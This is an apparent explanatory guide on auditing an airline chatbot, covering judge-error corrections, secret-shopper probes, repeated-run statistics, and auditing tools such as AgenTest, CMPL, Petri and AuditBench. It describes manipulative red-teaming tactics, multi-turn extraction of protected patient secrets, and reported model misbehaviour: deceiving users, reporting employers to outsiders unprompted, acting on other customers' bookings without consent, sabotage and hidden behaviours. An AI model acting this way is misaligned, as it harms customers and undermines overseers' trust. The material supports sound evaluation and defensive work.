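If the airline knows its checker's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the flagged rate to the failure rate. Let θ be the true failure rate, p the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from failures that the checker catches and from acceptable answers that it gets wrong:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp), and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

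θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The method dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in all three inputs. For the airline, p is 0.02132, so θ = (0.02132 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent. This is correct, but it depends on subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

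The table below shows how many failures the airline would calculate if the true specificity were 98 per cent but the airline assumed a slightly different value.

| Specificity the airline assumes | Estimated failures in all 100,000 conversations | Estimated failures in the 500 refund conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | −77 | 149 |
| 97.9% | 36 | 150 |
| 98.0% | 150 | 150 |
| 98.1% | 263 | 150 |
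| 98.2% | 376 | 151 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity moves the estimate for the whole log by more than 100 failures, and an error of two-tenths can make it negative. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a point (one standard error) would take about 19,600 human-labelled acceptable answers, so the airline can't use this method for its overall rate. In the refund conversations, where failures are common, the same errors make almost no difference. An error in sensitivity matters much less for the whole log. Assuming a sensitivity of 80 per cent instead of 90 would raise the estimate from 150 failures to 169.

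Researchers have run into both limits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to products recommended by language models. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1 per cent and a specificity of 96.8 per cent when deciding whether two reviewers' comments were similar. The formula gave a negative result whenever the model flagged fewer than 3.2 per cent of pairs, and the researchers replaced those results with zero.

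The correction fails when a checker flags nothing, because the formula can only return zero or less when p is zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate found no failures in 100 test conversations, while human review confirmed 23 separate defects.

### Correcting the checker with a small human sample

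Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct approach. People label a random sample of the conversations, and the auditor measures how far the checker's flagged rate in that sample differs from the real failure rate. The auditor then subtracts the difference from the flagged rate in the whole log:

estimated failure rate = flagged rate in the log − (flagged rate in the sample − failure rate in the sample)

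The checker flags 142 of the airline's 500 refund conversations, or 28.4 per cent. Suppose people read a random 100 of the 500 and find 30 failures, while the checker flagged 28 of the same 100. The checker's rate is two points too low in this sample, so the airline adds two points to 28.4 and estimates a failure rate of 30.4 per cent, or 152 failures. The standard error of this estimate is about nine failures, compared with about 20 if the airline used only the 100 human labels.

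The auditor doesn't have to know the sensitivity or specificity to use this method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it is also more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when both use the same labels.

For rare failures, though, correcting the checker's count can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the checker. Suppose people label 1,000 conversations from the whole log. If they simply scale up the failures they find, the standard error is about 120 failures. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, it rises to about 450 with prediction-powered inference and about 500 with the Rogan–Gladen correction. This is because the sample contains about 20 false flags, and that number varies by chance by four or five, which is more than the one or two real failures in the sample. Each false flag in the sample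 stands for 100 conversations in the log.

A tuned version called PPI++ guards against this by giving the checker a weight, λ:

estimated failure rate = failure rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the log − flagged rate in the sample)

With λ at 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ at 0 the checker's output isn't used. For the airline's whole log the best weight is about 0.06, which lowers the standard error only from 122 failures to 119, so the checker adds almost nothing to a random sample when failures are this rare. The airline would do better to treat the flagged conversations as a separate stratum. If people read 500 of the 2,132, they will find about 32 real failures and can estimate the number among all the flags to within about 20. But even if they read another 500 conversations that weren't flagged and found no failures, the checker could still have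 missed almost 600.

Better judges make the corrections more useful. Lee and colleagues compared corrected verdicts with the same number of human labels used alone. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, human labels alone were more precise than the corrected verdicts of any of the seven judges. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough that its corrected verdicts were more precise than human labels alone.

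An airline can sometimes save money by reusing last month's human labels with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the failure rate has changed, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the period being measured.

But a judge's accuracy can change with the system it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. On biology exam questions, one judge's J was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. When one set of labels was used to correct two models' scores, the comparison could favour the less accurate model with high confidence. An airline that has replaced its chatbot's model should therefore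 collect new labels before deciding whether the change helped.

People should label each conversation before they see the checker's verdict, because seeing it tends to sway them towards agreeing. In the study of product recommendations, the labelling form showed the verdict.

### How well language models judge conversations

A study by the bank Nubank covers a situation close to the airline's. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) compared a language-model judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three specialist analysts, using data from real support conversations. With short handwritten instructions, the judge's accuracy on four tests ranged from 58 to 78 per cent. After software tuned the instructions using the analysts' labels, accuracy ranged from 73 to 89 per cent.

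On one test, the judge scored 69 per cent with handwritten instructions, while always giving the more common verdict would have scored 78. With tuned instructions it scored 89 per cent, but the dataset had only 90 examples, and only about 27 of them were left for the final test. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now old, and a current one might do better. Still, a judge with a specificity of 89 per cent would raise nearly 11,000 false flags in the airline's log.

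Tuning also made different judge models agree with one another, but judges that agree can still be wrong. On the largest test, some pairs agreed almost perfectly after tuning, but GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was 82 per cent.

Many other studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then:

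κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judge models with human annotators, whose kappa with one another averaged 0.80. It put 27 of the models in its top, human-level tier.

Agreement is often lower on conversations that need expert judgement, both among experts and between experts and model judges. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of training, their kappa with each other was between 0.45 and 0.64, and the model judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) tested model judges on emotional-support replies. The judges' kappa with the average of two clinically trained experts was 0.63 to 0.72, while the experts'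 agreement with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, depending on which quality they rated.

A model used as a judge can agree well with humans overall but poorly on one criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as judges of replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.74. The vote's kappa varied by criterion, from 0.34 on whether the reply embellished to 0.97 on whether it failed to refer the user to help.

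Measured agreement also depends on the human standard used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median agreement of 83 per cent between LLM judges and experts across 13 studies. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83 per cent of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51 per cent.

None of these figures measures how many failures the airline's judge would miss. Failures are so rare that a checker that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect human reviewer on 99.85 per cent of the airline's conversations, but its sensitivity would be zero. Kappa is also hard to interpret when failures are rare. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores in 97 per cent of cases on one measure, yet their kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation had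 received the top score. An auditor should ask for sensitivity and specificity, measured separately for each rule.

Zhang and colleagues counted the failures that their automated gate missed. In one batch of test conversations, human review found nine recurring problems with the ordering chatbot, of which the gate had caught two. In a later batch of 100 conversations, the gate caught none of the 23 defects. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but its rubric had only three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice, and personalisation. It marked 113 of 114 notes about the order basket or the confirmation step as faults of brand voice. The judge's scores didn't affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

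This was one company's product, and its test script used more complicated orders than real customers would, so the catch rate might be higher on live traffic. The human standard was imperfect too. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. Auditors can still easily check for the same cause elsewhere by planting a few known failures in the data and seeing whether they reach the final report.

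### Failures that rules miss

A search for forbidden claims can't find an omission, such as a missing refund deadline. The auditor needs a rule requiring the answer to include the deadline. NIST's completeness check can find some omissions without such a rule, but only when the missing advice is in the source document.

Other failures depend on facts outside the log. For example, a customer may say they haven't flown yet when they have. *MemComposer* warns its auditor about customers who falsely claim insurance, gold status or a cancelled flight. If the chatbot never looked up the booking, the log contains only the customer's claim. A checker can flag the missing look-up, but the auditor has to check the booking database to find out whether the answer was right.

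Harm that builds up over several turns is easy to miss when the checker reads one reply at a time. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test conversations, the customer asks what is in the basket, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the chatbot to confirm the order anyway. A cheerful confirmation looks fine on its own, and the checker can see the danger only by connecting the allergy with the items already in the basket. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the checker the basket's contents before and after each turn, but they haven't yet tested how much this helps.

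Checking answers against rules also can't reveal a mistake in the policy the rules came from. If Air Canada's web page had contained the same error as its chatbot, comparing the two would not have caught it. An airline's refund policy may also break consumer law, in which case a chatbot that follows it gives unlawful answers. Somebody has to review the policy itself, because checking more conversations against the same rules won't reveal these problems.

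Finally, some failures aren't covered by any written rule. Half of the 30 recurring problems that Zhang and colleagues confirmed were in areas such as safety and order tracking, for which the judge's rubric had no category. The airline can add an "other" category to its rubric and have people read part of the random sample without a checklist. When they find a new kind of failure, the auditor can write a rule for it and check older logs against it to find out when the problem began.

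## Building and grading a secret shopper probe

The airline can also turn its refund rule into a probe, such as the one in this table.

| Part of the probe | What the airline writes |
|---|---|
| Situation | A customer who has completed the trip asks for a refund |
| Customer's facts | Economy return ticket, both flights taken last week, no delay or cancellation |
| Customer's goal | Get some money back, or find out how to claim it |
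| Opening message | "Hi, I got home on Sunday. How do I get some of my fare back?" |
| Required point | The airline gives no refund after travel |
| Forbidden points | Inviting a claim, giving a deadline for claims, starting a refund |
| Source | The refund policy, with the date of the version used |
| Clean-up | Withdraw any claim, close any support request, restore the booking |

### One probe from start to finish

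The auditor first chooses a situation to test. A policy with exceptions contains several. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests from business rules. The system splits each rule into scenarios with three parts: the conditions, the customer's request, and what the chatbot must, may or must not do in response.

One AgenTest example is the fictional airline that Kang and colleagues also used, which allows cancellation on any one of four grounds. AgenTest derives four scenarios in which the chatbot may cancel, one for each ground, and two in which it must not. In those two, none of the grounds can apply. For example, a customer who booked three days ago has missed the 24-hour limit but may still cancel if the ticket is business class.

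To test its refund rule, the airline also needs a probe in which a refund is due, such as a request from a customer with an unused refundable ticket. Otherwise a chatbot that refused every refund would get full marks.

The details the customer gives have to match the airline's records. If the chatbot looks up the booking and finds nothing, the conversation turns to finding the booking and never reaches the refund rule. AgenTest searches its test database for a record that meets the conditions, and changes one if none does. On a live system, staff can create a test booking and mark it as flown.

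The test customer also needs answers to questions the auditor didn't foresee, just as the medical callers needed standard replies. By default, AgenTest's simulated user states its task, supplies the facts it knows when the chatbot asks, and confirms when asked to. It gives one nudge if the conversation stalls, and stops once the chatbot has completed or refused the task.

The probe should go through the chat window customers use, in a new session. A question sent straight to the underlying language model would bypass the airline's instructions, document search and filters, which all affect the answers customers get.

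The record of a probe should contain everything a good log does, plus the attempt number and how the run ended, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists for repeated tests. The transcript is enough to grade most answers, but the tool calls show whether the chatbot started a refund while telling the customer that none was available.

The auditor then grades the conversation by comparing it with the required and forbidden points. If the chatbot replies, "Refunds after travel are unusual, but you're welcome to send us the form," it fails because it has left out the required point and invited a claim. The auditor should set the points before the run, as AgenTest does, because it is tempting to accept a nearly right answer after reading it.

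The grader has to look at the whole conversation. In about 60 per cent of the runs in which Quan and colleagues found a failure, the failure did not show in the final state of the database. In some of these runs, the chatbot changed a booking before the customer agreed, and the final booking was the same as if it had waited for consent. AgenTest uses code to check tool calls and records, and a language model to judge wording. The model must support each verdict with quotations, and code checks that they appear in the transcript.

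Some runs can't be graded fairly, for example because the simulated user stopped following its task. The auditor should set these aside as invalid and report how many there were. Technical errors are harder to classify. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests AI agents on 507 business tasks, counts them as failures. That is reasonable from a customer's point of view, but the airline should count them separately because rewriting the refund instructions won't stop the chat from crashing.

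Finally, the auditor undoes any changes the probe caused. *One Success Isn't Reliability* passes an agent only if it makes the required changes and no others, and the airline can apply the same test by comparing its records before and after the chat. The airline should then withdraw any resulting claim and tag the conversation in the log so that a log audit doesn't count it as a real customer's. The tag must be somewhere the chatbot can't read it.

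Clean-up also affects the statistics. If the chatbot opens a refund claim in one run, it may answer differently in the next because a claim already exists. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the usual formulas for repeated runs hold only when earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. AgenTest resets its test environment between runs. An airline can't reset its live systems, but it can create ten identical bookings and use one for each run.

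### Where ideal answers come from, and how they go stale

The best source for an ideal answer is the policy itself. A language model can draft answers from other material, but a person has to check them. AgenTest had GPT-4.1 extract rules from the chatbots' instructions, the descriptions of their tools, and the model's general knowledge of the business. Two human annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, judged 88 per cent of the 551 resulting scenarios correct. The share was 100 per cent for scenarios based on tool descriptions, 91 per cent for those based on instructions and 81 per cent for those based on general knowledge. The mistakes included invented rules, such as a ban on post-office-box addresses.

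Rules taken from a chatbot's instructions can also be out of date. If the instructions contain last year's refund rule, the chatbot will pass the test by giving last year's answer. An airline should therefore take its ideal answers from its current policy and use the instructions only to find subjects worth testing.

An answer key can also be too loose. The software company Red Hat, in its developer guide *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), recommends a file of fixed "golden queries", each with the tools the chatbot should call and the words its answer should contain. For an example question about returning electronics, the expected words are "return" and "days". A chatbot that gave the wrong number of days would still pass, so the key has to include the right number.

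Suppose the airline starts refunding the unused half of a return ticket from 1 June, and one of its probes is about a customer who flew out but not back. Until somebody updates the ideal answer, the probe will fail a chatbot that gives the new rule and pass one that gives the old rule. The airline can reduce this risk by storing the exact policy passage behind each probe. Software can compare that passage with the current policy every day and, if the text has changed, suspend the probe until a person has reviewed it.

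Red Hat advises making the agent's builder the owner of the golden queries, and reviewing the expected answers whenever the tools, instructions or model change. It warns that if an agent changes every week, the queries may become outdated too quickly to be worth maintaining. The builder is a sensible owner for queries about tool calls, but the policy's owner is a better choice for queries about refund rules, because that person knows first when a rule changes. A builder who has misread the policy may also put the same mistake into both the chatbot and its test.

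### Fixed questions, paraphrases and simulated users

The simplest probe sends the same words every time. If the answers get worse between Monday and Tuesday, a change in wording can't be the reason. But customers phrase the same question in many ways, and a chatbot may handle one phrasing well and another badly.

Paraphrases cover more of those ways but make failures harder to interpret. If the airline sends ten versions once each and three fail, it can't tell whether those three wordings confuse the chatbot or the chatbot fails at random. Sending five versions four times each makes it easier to tell. If six of the 20 answers are wrong and four of the six come from "where do I send the form?", the wording is probably the cause.

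Neither kind of probe works well with a chatbot that asks questions back. A simulated user can reply to whatever the chatbot says, which can expose failures that appear only after several turns, but no two conversations are the same. In *τ-bench* (2024), the forerunner of τ²-bench, each task has fixed customer instructions and a fixed starting database, but the simulated customer and the chatbot both word their messages anew in every run. A failure rate from such runs therefore applies to the whole situation rather than to any particular question.

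Simulated users also make mistakes of their own. Quan and colleagues compared AgenTest with an older tool, IntellAgent, whose simulated user sometimes leaked its private reasoning into its messages and so revealed the purpose of the test. They excluded those conversations. (Whether simulated users otherwise behave like real customers is a separate problem.)

An airline can use fixed questions for a nightly check, paraphrases to test whether a good result holds when the wording changes, and simulated users to look for new failures. When a simulated user finds a failure, the auditor can save its messages and replay them as a fixed script, though later messages may not make sense if the chatbot replies differently.

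### How many times to ask

If the chatbot gives a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, a single run misses the error 70 per cent of the time. The chance that ten independent runs all miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. Nine runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. For the same chance with rarer errors, it takes 59 runs if the answer is wrong 5 per cent of the time and 299 if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

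Ten correct answers in a row therefore don't prove much, since they are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when every run passes, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, which looks like certainty even though the true chance of success may be below one.

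Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways that are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programmers who can generate several solutions and keep one that works. An airline customer gets only one answer, so *τ-bench* introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If c of n runs were correct, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

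pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose the chatbot answers the refund probe correctly in seven runs out of ten, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 3, pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of three runs is correct, which is 1 − C(3, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 1/120, or 99 per cent. pass^k estimates the chance that all three are correct, which is C(7, 3)/C(10, 3) = 35/120, or 29 per cent. A reported "99 per cent pass rate over three attempts" is therefore ambiguous unless the report names the measure.

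pass^k also distinguishes chatbots that have the same average success rate over a set of probes. Suppose one chatbot always answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, while another has a 70 per cent chance of success on every question. Both average 70 per cent, but with eight attempts per question, pass^k is 70 per cent for the first and 6 per cent for the second. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran each of 500 tasks ten times, interprets a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

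Red Hat uses the name "pass@k" for another test. It sends the same query eight times and passes the agent if its success rate meets a threshold, for example 85 per cent, which means at least seven correct runs. With that threshold, a chatbot that is wrong 30 per cent of the time would pass about one night in four, and one that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would fail about one night in 17. Eight runs a night are enough to catch a badly broken answer within a few nights, but a single night's result is weak evidence either way. For an error as costly as a false promise of a refund, the airline could investigate every wrong answer and use the threshold only for less serious errors.

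All this assumes the runs are independent. If the website stores answers to common questions, ten identical messages may return the same stored reply ten times.

### AgenTest

Most of the failures in AgenTest came from how the simulated customer behaved. Quan and colleagues tested the airline, retail and telecoms chatbots of τ²-bench, each built on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They built working tests for 504 of their 551 scenarios. In the first round, the simulated customer made each request plainly. In two later rounds, it used one of 67 strategies, such as agreeing to a change before hearing the details, narrowly missing a condition, or stating something false as if it were settled.

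On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the plain requests exposed violations in only six scenarios, compared with 89 for all three rounds together. The comparison isn't quite even because the full test used three times as many conversations, but the share of conversations with a failure also rose, from 1.2 to 7.7 per cent. Choosing strategies at random exposed violations in 84 scenarios, so the system's memory of which strategies had worked before added little. For the airline, this suggests that a probe that asks politely about refunds may pass many times while a customer who writes "your colleague already approved my refund, I just need the form" gets the wrong answer.

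The most worrying failures involved other people's bookings. In one example, Alice asks the airline's chatbot to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the chatbot adds it and charges Bob's credit card. The chatbot's instructions require it to identify the user, but no written rule requires the reservation to belong to that user, and the booking tool accepts any reservation number. About half the violations on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (45 of 89) were of unwritten rules, which ordinary test questions based on the policy would be unlikely to cover.

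AgenTest found many more violations than the three older tools it was compared with, which together found 26 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But it missed 20 of those 26, mostly in long conversations where the customer wanted several things. AgenTest checks one rule at a time, so it rarely creates such conversations. An airline should include at least a few probes in which the customer asks for a refund, a seat change and compensation in one chat.

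AgenTest counts only violations that its authors confirmed after reading every conversation themselves. They confirmed 161 of the 195 violations that the automatic grader reported, or 83 per cent. The rate was much lower for the plain requests, where failures were rare. Subtracting the later rounds from the totals leaves 38 reports, of which they confirmed 19.

These were benchmark chatbots rather than live ones. AgenTest needs the chatbot's instructions, its tool descriptions and a database that it can reset, so an airline would have to run it on a copy of its own system. The airline could then use the conversations that exposed failures as ordinary probes of the live chatbot.

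### CMPL

Some failures appear only under persistent questioning. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tested whether an agent would reveal private information it was instructed to protect. In one scenario, the agent represented a hospital and answered an insurer's questions about a claim. It was allowed to discuss the patient's current treatment but not information such as the family's medical history.

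The CMPL method (Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage) divides the questioner's work between two modules. A strategist reads the conversation so far and updates a plan, which might include "probe gently for hereditary factors". A question writer then turns the current step into a polite message that fits the insurance claim. A separate auditor model, which takes no part in the conversation, is given the secret and checks after every turn whether the agent has revealed it. The conversation ends when the agent reveals the secret or finishes its task, or after 100 turns.

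With an invented patient, the auditor knows the secret and can check the agent's reply against it, as they would against an ideal answer. If they asked about a real patient, they couldn't tell whether a plausible reply revealed a fact or made one up.

The version of CMPL that planned several steps ahead extracted family history in 65 per cent of conversations, and the version that chose a new tactic each turn did so in 75 per cent. An earlier method that sent separate single messages succeeded for 15 per cent of patients, with 100 tries per patient, and an earlier multi-turn method succeeded for 55 per cent. Each figure is based on only 20 patients, so the gap between 55 and 75 per cent is four people and could be chance. The results were clearer in a second scenario, in which an agent used a candidate's calendar to arrange a job interview. CMPL extracted details of the candidate's other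 job interviews in 55 per cent of conversations, while neither earlier method extracted anything.

An agent can also leak private information without stating it. In one conversation the agent mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly inferred that the patient had depression. To measure such leaks, CMPL has a predictor guess the secret 20 times from resampled versions of the conversation. If the same guess comes up often enough, for example 90 per cent of the time, the auditor compares it with the truth. This comparison is essential because the predictor also wrongly diagnosed every patient who had no mental health condition.

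Human annotators found that the auditor missed one explicit leak in each set of 20 family-history conversations and raised no false alarms. The choice of questioner mattered much more. The success rate for family history rose from 55 to 65 to 90 per cent as the questioner model grew from 8 to 32 to 70 billion parameters. A clean result may therefore mean only that the questioner was too weak. The questioners and the agent under test are all old and small by current standards, so these percentages are a poor guide to today's systems.

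The rates also don't apply to ordinary customers. With a cooperative questioner, the agents usually finished within two to five turns and leaked nothing. An airline could use the method to test whether someone posing as a relative can obtain a passenger's travel dates, but it should report the result separately from its refund probes.

### Petri

Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, *Petri* (2025), gives the test customer's role to an AI agent with much more freedom. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a paragraph in ordinary language that describes the scenario and what to look for. The agent, called the auditor, then invents the details, writes the instructions for the model under test, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the model calls. If the model refuses a request, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different approach. A judge model extracts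 quotations from the transcript, then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user.

In the first published test, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. It used five models as both auditor and judge, which gave 25 scores per seed for each model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at what Anthropic called concerning rates. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seeds, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results.

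Anthropic says the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they depend on which seeds the researcher includes. Many seeds don't try to provoke the behaviour a given score measures. An average deception score is therefore not a failure rate, though it can help researchers compare two models on the same seeds.

Petri is more useful for discovering what to test next. While reading transcripts, the researchers noticed that models sometimes tried to report an employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. They changed one factor at a time, much as the medical secret shoppers did with insurance. Models were more likely to report to outsiders when the company's leaders were clearly implicated. But some tried to report things the documents described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. This suggests they were partly responding to the style of the story.

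The problem for an airline is that ordinary Petri tests a model in a setting the auditor invents. Anthropic later added an option called Dish, which uses a product's real instructions and surrounding software. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, it works with three coding products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. To do the same for its website, an airline would have to build its own connection, and it would lose the rollback feature because a customer can't rewind a live chat.

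Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that people will see the results as independent of any AI company. That was sensible, because Petri ranks its maker's models against competitors'.

### Repeating probes to detect silent changes

A supplier may change a language model without telling the companies that rent it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each request asked for a single token (a word or part of a word) and the probabilities that the model gave to the possible choices. Shifts in those probabilities suggested 37 changes across 29 of the services. When the researchers asked some of the providers for confirmation, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

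The method costs about 14 cents a year per service, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, but it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output text. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, then sends them repeatedly. Even a tiny change to the model can change which token it favors on these prompts. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method was about as accurate as those that use the probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

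Such tests can show the airline that its supplier's model has probably changed, but not whether the refund answers are now worse. They also miss changes that the airline makes to its own instructions or documents. The airline needs to run its ordinary probes on a schedule to catch those. Red Hat runs its golden queries every night against live agents, because a new prompt or model can alter an agent's behaviour without any change to the code. It's also worth reusing AgenTest's scenarios when the model changes, because the chatbots violated 89 scenarios on one model and 121 on the other with the same instructions and tools.

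The running score described earlier takes longer to detect a modest decline than a severe one. At eight probes a night, it would need about six nights to detect a failure rate of 15 per cent, even if the rate was that high from the start. A change that makes every refund answer wrong would set off the alarm on the first night.

The alarm can go off for reasons other than a fault in the chatbot. The policy may have changed and left the ideal answer out of date, or somebody may have updated the grader or the simulated user. The auditor can test the grader by having it regrade last month's transcripts. If it fails answers that it used to pass, the grader has changed. Keeping some fixed questions in every nightly run helps rule out the simulated user as the cause.

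### Checking the auditing agents

Practitioners have started to worry about the same problem. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built AI agents to help people audit shopping chatbots, then interviewed four specialists in responsible AI about the results. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." The specialists wanted to know when somebody had last updated the agent that suggests attacks, and whether it covered current techniques. One feared that its suggestions would "converge upon averages" and so leave too much unexplored. Another asked whether she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix.

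Four interviews can't show how common these concerns are, but the other half of the study gives a reason to take them seriously. When 71 people audited a chatbot, an average of 4.0 per cent of their attacks succeeded without AI help and 14.2 per cent with it. But the participants decided what counted as a success, and they could see an AI detector's output. When the detector flagged a turn, they chose the same category of failure 96 per cent of the time. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-written reports unedited. Some of the increase may therefore be due to the detector's influence on their judgement. Park and colleagues recommend recording the version of every auditing agent and evaluating the agents regularly, since a fall in failures could mean that the chatbot has improved or that the auditing agent has got worse at finding them.

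Petri's records show many auditing failures. Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal or kept pressing the model until it misbehaved. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused its role with that of the model under test in about 10 per cent of transcripts. When GPT-5 was a judge, it gave some OpenAI models better ratings for behaviour than the other judges did.

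The most direct way to check an auditor is to give it a system with a known fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, that the models don't disclose when asked. An auditing agent's success varied greatly with how the behaviour had been implanted, so an auditor that finds a planted fault may miss the same fault implanted another way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The test was small, and it was made easier because the sabotaging models hadn't been trained to hide what they did.

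An airline can do the same for very little money. It can make a private copy of its chatbot, add an instruction allowing refunds within 90 days of travel, and run the whole set of probes on the copy. If the probes find no violations, the airline needs to fix them before relying on them. It should also plant subtler faults, such as a refund promise that appears only when the customer mentions a bereavement.

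## Why a probe may not get the answer a real user gets

Planting faults shows that the airline's probes can detect a bad answer, but not that customers get the same answers as the probes. The answers may differ because the test customer behaves unlike a real one, the probe reaches the model by another route, or the model or the operator detects the test.

### People are harder to help than simulated users

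The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

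When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group.

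In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the model gave its answer. Often the person had left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and only seven of those people added more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

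At least another 30 points were lost between the model's answer and what the person took from it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions people chose were correct only slightly more often. Neither a log audit nor a probe that grades the chatbot's reply can detect this loss. The airline would have to ask human testers after the chat whether they think they can get a refund.

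Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients, which named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than people did. The simulated scores were also no guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. A regression slope of 1 would mean that they tracked the human scores point for point, but the slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming a condition, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action. The simulated results were also oddly uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs ended in the right course of action or none did.

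This limits what an auditor can gain by correcting a large simulated test with a small human one. If the simulator's scores are unrelated to people's scores, a tuned correction such as PPI++ would give the simulator a weight of about zero, and the auditor might as well use the human results alone.

The participants imagined their symptoms. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Better follow-up questions from a newer model may recover some of the missing information, which would help with the first loss more than the second.

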